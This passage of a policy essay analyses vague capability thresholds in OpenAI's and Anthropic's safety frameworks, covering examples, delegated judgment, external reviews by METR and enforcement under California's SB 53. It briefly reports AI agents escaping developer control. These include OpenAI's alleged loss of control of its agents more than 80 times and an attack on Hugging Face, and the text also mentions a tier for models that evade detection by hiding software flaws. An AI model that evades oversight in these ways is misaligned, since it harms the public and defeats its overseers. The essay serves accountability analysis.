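Changing a number is safer when the person who changes it has nothing to gain from the result. A developer could set the date of the next review in advance and apply the old number to any model already in training. New York's requirement to publish reasons doesn't impose either rule, but it makes a self-serving change easier to notice.

### Whether definitions change how people read words

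All this assumes that when drafters define a word with a number, readers use the number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines words for probability this way. In its reports, which include a table of the definitions, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" one above 66%, and "unlikely" one below 33%.

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the method in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the table, and others saw a numerical range next to the word in the sentence.

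The volunteers' answers differed widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, even among those who had the table. For example, many gave figures well below 90% for "very likely". Those who saw the range beside the word gave answers closer to the official meaning.

In a 2012 study of a national sample of Americans, the same researchers found that interpretations were related to political ideology and views on climate change. Numbers in the text helped people regardless of those views. In 2014, with Michael Smithson, they extended the comparison to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Again, putting the ranges in the sentences brought readers closer to the definitions than a table did.

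The result about ideology is encouraging for safety thresholds, because people who disagree about AI may also read "significant" in ways that suit their views. But the experiments differ from safety evaluations in ways that limit how much they can show. The volunteers were mostly ordinary readers working through short sentences, while a developer's evaluators have time, training and a professional duty to look up definitions. Unlike the volunteers, evaluators also have an employer with a stake in the answer. Probability runs along a single scale from 0 to 1, while "meaningful assistance" has several dimensions and no comparable scale. The experiments also tested only whether readers understood what an author meant, not whether they then made the right decision.

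The point about placement probably applies to experts too, because they, like everyone else, seldom look up a word they think they already know. OpenAI defines severe harm in a footnote on the first page of its *Preparedness Framework*, but its table of thresholds begins four pages later, under a heading that repeats the phrase without the figures. OpenAI could easily print "thousands of deaths or grave injuries" in the heading.

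## Examples and delegated judgment as remedies

A drafter who can't justify a numerical threshold can give examples of how a vague word applies to particular models, or appoint someone to apply it. OpenAI and Anthropic do both. Examples let the drafter settle some cases in advance, while the appointed person decides each case once the test results are in.

### How examples narrow a vague word

In the earlier promise to add safeguards for "significant uplift", the admissible cutoffs ran from 1.5 to 4. Suppose the developer announces that an uplift of 2.5 is significant. That excludes every cutoff above 2.5, so an uplift of 3 is no longer borderline. If the developer also announces that an uplift of 1.8 is not significant, only the cutoffs between 1.8 and 2.5 remain. The two examples shrink the width of the borderline region from 2.5 to 0.7 without requiring the developer to defend an exact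 cutoff.

A clear case, such as an uplift of 5, does not rule out any admissible cutoff, but it is still worth including because an evaluator who disagrees with it has probably mistaken the scale or the baseline. Clear non-cases help detect the opposite mistake, where an evaluator counts a result that falls below every admissible cutoff.

When uplift has several dimensions, the reason for a verdict is a better guide to later decisions than the verdict itself. In an earlier example, model A tripled the chance of success for 50 trained people, and model B halved the time that 10,000 people needed. A ruling that A gives significant uplift doesn't settle whether B does too. If the developer adds that A counts because it leads to attacks that would otherwise never have succeeded, then B probably doesn't count, since it only brings attacks forward. If A instead counts because more attackers would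 succeed before the police found them, B probably counts too. Judges use precedents in a similar way, by asking whether a new case shares the features that justified the old decision.

### The examples in OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. Each tier has a description and examples. Some examples explain a vague phrase, while others only repeat it.

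| Tier | Vague phrase in the description | Matching example | What the example adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, Tier 2 | "Operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Technical novelty in finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Novelty, but no explanation of the phrase |
| Cyber, Tier 3 | "Hardened" targets | Adapting to "hardened security defenses" | Almost nothing |
| Biological and chemical, Tier 2 | "Meaningful" assistance | Information similar to what an expert would give in person | A familiar comparison |
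| Biological and chemical, Tier 3 | "Novel threat vector" | "Discovery of novel agents" | Almost nothing |
| Loss of control, Tier 2 | "Reliably evade detection" | Hidden flaws in software that survive expert review | A result that evaluators can test for |

The biological examples are useful partly because the contrast between tiers shows evaluators that detailed instructions are not enough for Tier 2. A model that gives step-by-step guidance "with specific parameters" and fixes common failures belongs in Tier 1. To reach Tier 2, it has to supply what a non-specialist would struggle to find and make troubleshooting succeed. But the example compares the model with the "open internet or manuals" without giving a date, while the description compares it with the tools of 2021. Someone who relied on the example might therefore use today's internet as the baseline.

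The Tier 2 cyber description covers a model that automates either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of flaws. But the example joins several abilities with "and", including scaling up attacks, novelty and consistency. Evaluators who expect a model to have all of them will set a higher standard than the description does.

The cyber examples would have done little to settle the dispute over OpenAI's July models. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, but its examples don't indicate how many systems count as "many", and they don't describe a novel attack strategy or one that falls just short of being novel.

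These entries describe types of ability. They don't name a model, an incident or a test result, and none shows why a case narrowly fell short, so a lawyer would not recognise them as examples. OpenAI could draw better examples from its past decisions. It ruled out High cyber capability for GPT-5.2-Codex because the model was not consistent enough, and it later designated Astra as Critical. A short account of each decision, placed beside the relevant tier, would show what OpenAI took "consistency" and "hardened" to mean when it applied them.

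### The European Commission's cases of "significant harm"

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) explain the phrase by listing factors, such as how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, and by giving examples that do and do not count.

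In one case, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as exercising to excess without rest or water. The ban applies if some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer something like a heart attack. In another case, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may feel unwell and stressed, but the Commission does not count this as significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it.

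These cases are more useful than OpenAI's because they come with reasons. For example, a dieting chatbot that leaves its users hungry and irritable for a month resembles the smoking case, provided they become healthier. If it drives some of them into an eating disorder, the harm is neither temporary nor outweighed, and the chatbot is closer to the exercise case.

The two examples still leave a wide gap between a heart attack, which is plainly significant, and a month of discomfort, which plainly isn't. Many real disputes will fall in that gap, such as one over a chatbot that costs its users a week's wages. The Commission also gives the example of scams that target older people and are likely to cause them significant financial harm. This example shows that losing money can count, but it leaves the amount vague.

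### Examples as a remedy for the other two faults

An example can remove an ambiguity if the two readings give different results for it. Anthropic did this by giving 81-fold as its example of a doubled rate of progress, which rules out the reading in which 18-fold would be enough. California's legislature could have done the same in SB 53 by adding that an incident with 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries meets the threshold. An example with 60 deaths would not have helped, because both readings cover it.

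Examples are less reliable for supplying an omitted condition. Suppose a framework's example of significant uplift is a model that raises a novice's success rate to 12%, from 2% with the tools of 2021. A reader can't tell whether the year is part of the rule or just a detail of the example. The developer could later use a different baseline and say it never promised to use 2021. If a condition matters, the drafter should state it as a condition and use the example to illustrate it.

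Readers may also treat a list of examples as complete. The OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* applies to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. It gives four examples, including frontier models that OpenAI plans to release and agents that greatly extend what AI can do. A non-agentic model that only OpenAI's researchers use may not match any of the four. Someone who worked from the list alone could leave it out, even though the framework would cover it if it had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

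Courts sometimes narrow a general phrase to fit the examples before it. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court considered a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles, defined to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits that last phrase, but the Court held that the law did not cover one, because the list called to mind vehicles that run on land. A framework whose examples all involve chatbots could give readers a similarly narrow idea of "model". Drafters can reduce the risk by choosing varied examples and stating that coverage depends on the general test. OpenAI similarly says that its sample safeguards are not a "definitive checklist".

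### Whether examples make people agree

Researchers who pay people to label data face the same difficulty as drafters, because labellers often disagree about how to apply an instruction. Vivek Pradhan, Mike Schaekermann and Matthew Lease tested a remedy (*In Search of Ambiguity*, 2022). They asked online workers to find images that the instructions did not clearly classify. The person who commissioned the task then decided how to classify some of them, and the researchers added those decisions to the instructions. In experiments, workers who received the clarified instructions labelled images more accurately.

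A definition without examples may help less. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2016), Björn Ross and colleagues asked two groups of internet users to judge whether messages were hate speech, and showed only one group a definition. Seeing the definition led people to partly align their opinions with it but did not make their judgments more reliable, and agreement was very low overall.

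Neither experiment tested examples in a safety threshold. Labelling an image takes seconds and has few consequences for the worker, whereas an evaluator may spend weeks on one model and work for the company that wants to release it. "Hate speech" is also a contested term, and no example will change the reasons people disagree about it. The first experiment does suggest that drafters should take examples from the cases that confuse readers, not from the obvious ones.

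A developer could run its own test cheaply. Two evaluators would classify 100 invented models, once with the bare threshold and once with examples added. They would agree on some by luck, so researchers often use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose the evaluators would agree half the time by chance. If they agree on 80 of 100 models without examples, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If they agree on 90 with examples, it rises to 0.8. The test models should differ from the published examples, or the evaluators might only be copying answers. A high kappa also doesn't show that the answers are good, because a badly chosen example can lead everyone to the same mistake.

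### How OpenAI reaches a decision

However good its examples are, a framework will leave some cases for a person to decide. OpenAI does this in several steps.

1. Before deployment, staff run automated evaluations on every model that the framework covers.
2. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to interpret them.
3. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research.
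4. For a model that has crossed, staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report. The group judges whether they are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it where necessary.

In the third step, someone has to apply words such as "meaningful" and "hardened". OpenAI's standard is "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, which lets the group consider a result that nobody anticipated when designing the tests. The standard does not specify how to weigh one kind of evidence against another, so two groups could follow the procedure perfectly and reach different findings.

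The group depends heavily on the leadership it advises, which appoints its members and chair for renewable one-year terms. The chair makes the group's final decisions. The leadership can also act without the group, so the group can't block a release by delaying its advice. Only the board and its committee have authority over the chief executive, and OpenAI doesn't require either of them to review every decision.

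It is also unclear whether OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the group's finding that a model has High capability. OpenAI gives the group the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and gives the leadership "all final decisions", including whether to deploy. The chief executive can plainly reject the group's advice on safeguards. If he can't also overrule its finding, the public would learn that he had released a model against advice, but if he can, the finding might change and the public would see no conflict.

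### Anthropic's procedure and its staff surveys

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues search it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

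| Question | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can step in? | A board committee, which may review the decision, and the full board, which may reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary if the case relies heavily on competitors |
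| Who interprets unclear wording? | The Safety Advisory Group, on which models the framework covers | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| When must outsiders review the findings? | No fixed requirement | When a heavily redacted report covers a model past the AI research threshold, or when the Trust asks |

Anthropic has also asked its employees to judge whether a model fits a vague description. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. According to the model's system card, none of the 16 employees surveyed thought that the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

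Unanimity among 16 people is weaker evidence than it looks. If 17% of all the relevant staff would have answered yes, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.83¹⁶) that 16 people picked at random would all answer no, so the survey doesn't rule out that one colleague in six disagreed. The employees may also have had different ideas of what a drop-in replacement has to do. Asking each of them for a reason would help separate disagreement about the model from disagreement about the phrase.

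Employees' self-reports have become a poorer guide to Anthropic's current threshold, which concerns the rate of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees with Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated from benchmark scores that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Even if the employees were right about their productivity, progress had sped up by much less.

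### Arguments for leaving decisions to judgment

Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher, defends vague laws in *The Value of Vagueness* (2011). One of his examples is a British law against abandoning a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. A precise law could instead forbid leaving a child below a certain age alone for more than a certain number of minutes. It would be easy to apply, but it would punish some harmless absences and permit some dangerous ones. The vague law makes parents think about their particular child. Endicott concludes that precision can be arbitrary, because a precise rule may require results that have nothing to do with its purpose.

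His earlier book *Vagueness in Law* (2000) argues that a judge who decides a borderline case isn't necessarily imposing her will. A court has a duty to resolve the dispute even if the law doesn't determine the answer, and the judge's decision need not be arbitrary if she makes it for reasons connected with the purpose of the law.

Both points apply to safety thresholds. A model could help attackers in ways that no drafter thought to measure, and an evaluator who is allowed to judge "significant uplift" as a whole can take that help into account. A developer also has to decide whether to release a model even when the meaning of "significant" doesn't settle whether the model crosses the threshold.

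*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, makes a related argument about regulation. A regulator could require that AI systems be safe and secure, which is a principle, or that developers run a specified test, which is a rule. Rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage companies to tick boxes. Principles adapt better when the regulator doesn't yet know which behaviour would make people safest. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, because the risks are changing quickly, safety practices are immature and developers are in the best position to improve them. They expect regulation to become more specific over time. (Kaplow's point that rules pay off when similar cases recur often leads to much the same sequence.)

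These defences assume that somebody other than the regulated party makes the final decision. Endicott's parent has to answer to a court. Schuett and colleagues pair their principles with close oversight by regulators, and urge governments to build the necessary expertise quickly. A developer that applies its own vague threshold has the flexibility Schuett and colleagues recommend without the supervision.

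### Developers as judges in their own case

The objection to such an arrangement is at least as old as *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), in which the English judge Edward Coke ruled against the College of Physicians, which had fined and imprisoned a doctor for practising without its licence. One of his grounds was that the College could not judge a case to which it was also a party, since it kept half of each fine.

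A developer deciding whether its own model needs more safeguards has far more at stake than half a fine. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the "central principle" of Anthropic's policy is "trust", because the policy relies on flexible "strong arguments" and the company can change it at any time.

One of Anthropic's safety goals shows how much a company can decide alone. In February 2026 it set out to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to look for them, judged by whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October, after the company compared its automated system with the outsiders' results from April to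 September. "Substantial" could refer to the number of jailbreaks or to how dangerous they are. The comparison may be fair, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result.

People can favour themselves in this way without being dishonest. Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani surveyed nearly 1,000 law students for *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (2010). The students' policy preferences strongly influenced their answers about whether a statute was ambiguous, but that bias disappeared when they were asked whether ordinary readers would agree about its meaning. A safety group could similarly ask its members to predict how outsiders would read a threshold before saying how they read it themselves.

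### What outsiders can check

The easiest way to guard against self-serving judgment is to publish reasons. Critics have almost no way to challenge a finding that a model's uplift is not significant if the developer doesn't explain it. If the developer explains that the model helped only people who already had laboratory training, critics can dispute that fact or argue that helping trained people matters too. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, possibly in redacted or summarised form.

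Reasons also let outsiders check whether a developer is consistent, for example by noticing that it called an uplift of 2.5 significant but later called an uplift of 3 insignificant. This check works only if the developer publishes enough about each model for outsiders to compare them. It also can't detect a standard that was too lax from the start, because a developer that clears every model is still consistent.

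Anthropic's findings on AI research show how much a decision about a threshold can depend on unpublished reasons. Its threshold requires AI progress to reach double the normal rate. In August 2026 the company reported that its indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. On 10 November it announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the company relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The filing doesn't specify which models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. A reader can't tell from this whether the evidence changed after August or the company became more willing to rely on forecasts.

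#### External review

Outside reviewers can examine evidence that a company won't publish. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. When it published the review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, apparently in response to the review.

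METR also questioned the August finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

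That disagreement was mainly about evidence. The threshold is set at 2, and an estimate of 1.97 is so close that small changes in method could move it to the other side. METR's later estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is just as inconclusive. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. An independent reviewer can reduce bias in such a judgment but can't remove the uncertainty.

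The terms of a review limit how independent it can be. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes reviews harder to interpret, because readers would never see a review that the company had suppressed.

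The terms for the research on acceleration were better in one respect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of that evidence instead of Anthropic's. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR admits this reliance is greater than ideal.

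There is a serious argument for the redactions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that the causes were also commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic could partly address this problem by giving a second reviewer the same access. If two organisations with no stake in the company reached the same finding separately, readers would have less need to trust either of them.

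These reviews can't prevent a mistaken release decision if they arrive after the release, though they can improve the next decision. METR published its view of the July models almost four months after the date the report covered. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers for comments within 30 days, and the company hopes eventually to have the full review before its board considers a report.

The company also influences when an outside review is compulsory. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review if a significantly redacted report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. If Anthropic finds that no model has crossed it, the policy therefore doesn't require anyone else to check that finding. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for a review, but it had not done so when the August report came out, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.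 Anthropic invited METR in anyway, but critics can't count on it doing so for its next finding. It would be safer to require a review whenever an outside body judges that a model is near the threshold.

#### Audits of procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report and that at least 200 employees received the unredacted version. The auditor would not assess whether Anthropic was right to conclude that a threshold had not been crossed.

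Such an audit still has value, because skipping a step is one of the easier ways to avoid an unwelcome answer. It would be more useful for vague thresholds if the auditor also compared findings across models. She could then check whether the company had given the same weight to the same kind of evidence each time, without deciding where the threshold should be.

### Questions that belong to the drafters

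Delegation suits vagueness because even people who know the facts and understand the words must still decide, for example, whether an uplift of 2.5 is significant. A well-informed group that gives reasons could sensibly make that decision. By contrast, the drafters could settle an ambiguity or omission once for every model. If a decision-maker settles it privately instead, outsiders see only the verdict, and the next decision-maker may read the same words differently.

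In "cases of ambiguity" about whether its framework covers a model, OpenAI gives the final say to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI probably uses "ambiguity" to mean any kind of doubt. The framework covers some internal agents if they represent a "substantial increase" in capability, and the group may be the best judge of what is substantial. But OpenAI could say in the framework itself whether "deployment" includes running a model in an internal test. The framework requires the group to document its decision and reasoning, but does not require OpenAI to publish the resulting interpretation or amend the clause.

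The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had the same structure. OpenAI's internal experts judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That finding mattered only under OpenAI's reading of the safeguards clause, and critics could object to the reading because OpenAI disclosed it. If OpenAI had published only the finding, its choice of reading would have looked like part of the experts' judgment about the model.

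Expertise about models cannot settle whether Anthropic's November finding means that it has a "highly capable" model. Its policy defines a model as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the AI research threshold. But one way of meeting that threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, which is a fact about the company's research and not about any single model. Anthropic announced in its filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. The day before, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had tentatively assessed that this model had not. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true. Whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model determines whether a redacted report on its current models must have a full external review.

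The words "observe or expect" in the same threshold don't specify how soon the doubling has to come or how confident Anthropic has to be. A company might expect progress to double within three months or within ten years, and the wording covers both, though these are different situations. Forecasting is a proper task for experts, but they need to know which period to forecast.

Judgment can also lead a company to do more than its written policy requires. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The plans Anthropic lists beside its AI research threshold don't include a pause, although a separate commitment provides for delays when the company is clearly ahead of its competitors. A precise list of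 duties might have made Anthropic less willing to go beyond it. But because the pause was discretionary, Anthropic can also choose to end it.

Decision-makers can keep this freedom without hiding faults in the wording if they record which kind of question they answered. For a question of degree, such as whether an uplift is significant, they would publish their verdict and reasons. If they had to choose between readings of a clause or fill in a missing condition, they would send the clause back to the drafters and apply the stricter version in the meantime. Anthropic could clarify the review requirement with one sentence stating that, once it has met the threshold in either way, every significantly redacted Risk Report needs a full external review.

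## Unclear thresholds that the law makes binding

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework faced little more than criticism. California's SB 53 made those frameworks enforceable, so a court may now have to decide what "substantial" or "hardened" means in a document a company wrote for itself.

### What SB 53 requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the main duties. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenues above $500 million including its affiliates, must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and applying safeguards based on the results.

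The section doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or how precisely the developer must define them. Johnston, of the Midas Project, told Nolan in February that this set a low minimum standard. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer has complied with its framework. A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but unreasonable statement is not exempt.

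This exception covers only statements, so a developer that misreads its framework in good faith and omits a safeguard has still failed to comply. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court that adopted the strict reading could find that OpenAI had violated its framework by omitting the misalignment safeguards, but excuse OpenAI's public assurance that it had complied.

Under section 22757.15, a large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a forbidden statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) also identifies the Attorney General as the enforcer.

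The penalty clause is underspecified because it has no rule for counting violations. If a developer uses a model for 100 days without a promised safeguard, that could be one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or 100 violations, with a maximum of $100 million.

### What California has done since February

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex, but he did act after the attack on Hugging Face. He announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), which adds that his office is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

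The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, but not SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, court orders, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

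California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled people about how safely it tested its models. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

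The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state could use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. It can also argue that OpenAI's testing was unfair, or that it was a nuisance because it unreasonably endangered the public. Neither argument requires showing that any model had reached the Critical level, so the court might not have to decide whether the July attack used a "novel" strategy or how many systems count as "many". This makes OpenAI's wording less important, though the state may have chosen these claims for other reasons.

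Vague wording also gives little protection in a clear case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were under "constant oversight". People can disagree about how many gaps that allows, but this is hardly a borderline case if OpenAI did give that assurance. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

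Private groups brought a similar suit that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs can't collect SB 53's penalties, but they can seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property because of the conduct.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

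A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and the state can more easily prove that it was broken. In 2024, Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days. If a developer did the same today, the Attorney General could prove a breach of SB 53 from the dates alone. If the developer had promised only to test "regularly", a three-day delay would make no difference.

The exception for good-faith statements strengthens this incentive, because the vaguer a framework is, the more often a company can reasonably claim to have followed it. Courts also tend to treat general boasts, such as a claim to take safety seriously, as "puffery" that no reasonable person would rely on, but a false claim to have run a particular test can be fraud.

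Suppose a developer breaks two promises in a year. The state will prove both breaches if the promises are precise, but has a one in five chance of proving each if they are vague (these chances are invented). At the maximum penalty, the developer expects to pay $2 million if the promises are precise and $400,000 if they are vague. The $1.6 million difference is about 0.3% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Because the penalty depends on severity, missing a deadline by three days would probably cost far less than the maximum.

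The fines therefore give developers little reason to write vaguely. A developer may worry more about a public finding that it broke the law, but a clear breach of its own commitments was already embarrassing before SB 53.

A developer also has some reasons to be precise. After a disaster, a judge will interpret "appropriate safeguards" knowing that the safeguards failed, while a developer that promised a specific test can at least produce the results. If a precise promise proves mistaken, the developer can amend it, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. It can also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. It could therefore bind itself to an exact list of dangerous capabilities without publishing the list.

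### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its designated framework under SB 53, on 28 May 2026. Both this framework and the *Preparedness Framework* cover cyberattacks, but they differ more in their duties than in their thresholds.

| Cyber offence | *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle threshold | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | The same, but by doing so gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
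| Highest threshold | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or novel attack strategies | Almost identical |
| Duty at the middle threshold | High-standard security and specified kinds of safeguards | "Appropriate safety mitigations", as for every tier |
| Duty at the highest threshold | Halt development by default until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |

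The newer middle threshold adds an actor, but "substantial" and "small" are both vague, so OpenAI has two more grounds for finding that a model does not meet the threshold. The newer duties are much less specific. OpenAI allows continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that development should otherwise stop, but the document has no explicit rule like the one for Critical models and does not define an acceptable level of risk.

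Some passages describe what OpenAI does or might do without promising anything. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts, so it could consult none and still comply. It reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but doesn't commit to doing so again. Its firmest deadlines require it to check every six months whether to update reports on its most capable models, and to publish material changes to the framework within 30 days. Both match rules in the laws and codes that the document is meant to satisfy.

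One would expect this pattern if legal liability encourages vague drafting, but OpenAI gives a different reason for having two documents. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that the new one shows how its practices align with legal requirements, while the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI adds in the new framework that the older one doesn't depend on the computing thresholds in legislation.

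That explanation is reasonable, because a single document for California and the EU has to use legal definitions that might not suit OpenAI's engineers, and Anthropic makes a similar separation. The new framework appeared 15 weeks after the Midas Project's accusation, so OpenAI may have had liability in mind, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

Keeping the documents separate may preserve some of the more exact promises. OpenAI's lawyers might want to weaken the duty to halt development at the Critical level if breaking it carried a legal penalty. The drawback is that the clearest promise is in the document that is hardest to enforce.

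SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies whichever document a developer is describing, so OpenAI could break the law by falsely claiming to have followed the older *Preparedness Framework*. A court might also find that the older framework is itself legally binding. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the *Preparedness Framework* arguably fits that definition. The newer document also refers readers to it for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. OpenAI could answer that it has clearly designated the newer document as its SB 53 framework, and that the legislature let developers write their own frameworks so that they could decide which promises to make binding.

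### When a law is too vague to enforce

Under the American void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague. The doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. It exists because people need fair notice of what the law requires, and because officials shouldn't have enough discretion to enforce it arbitrarily.

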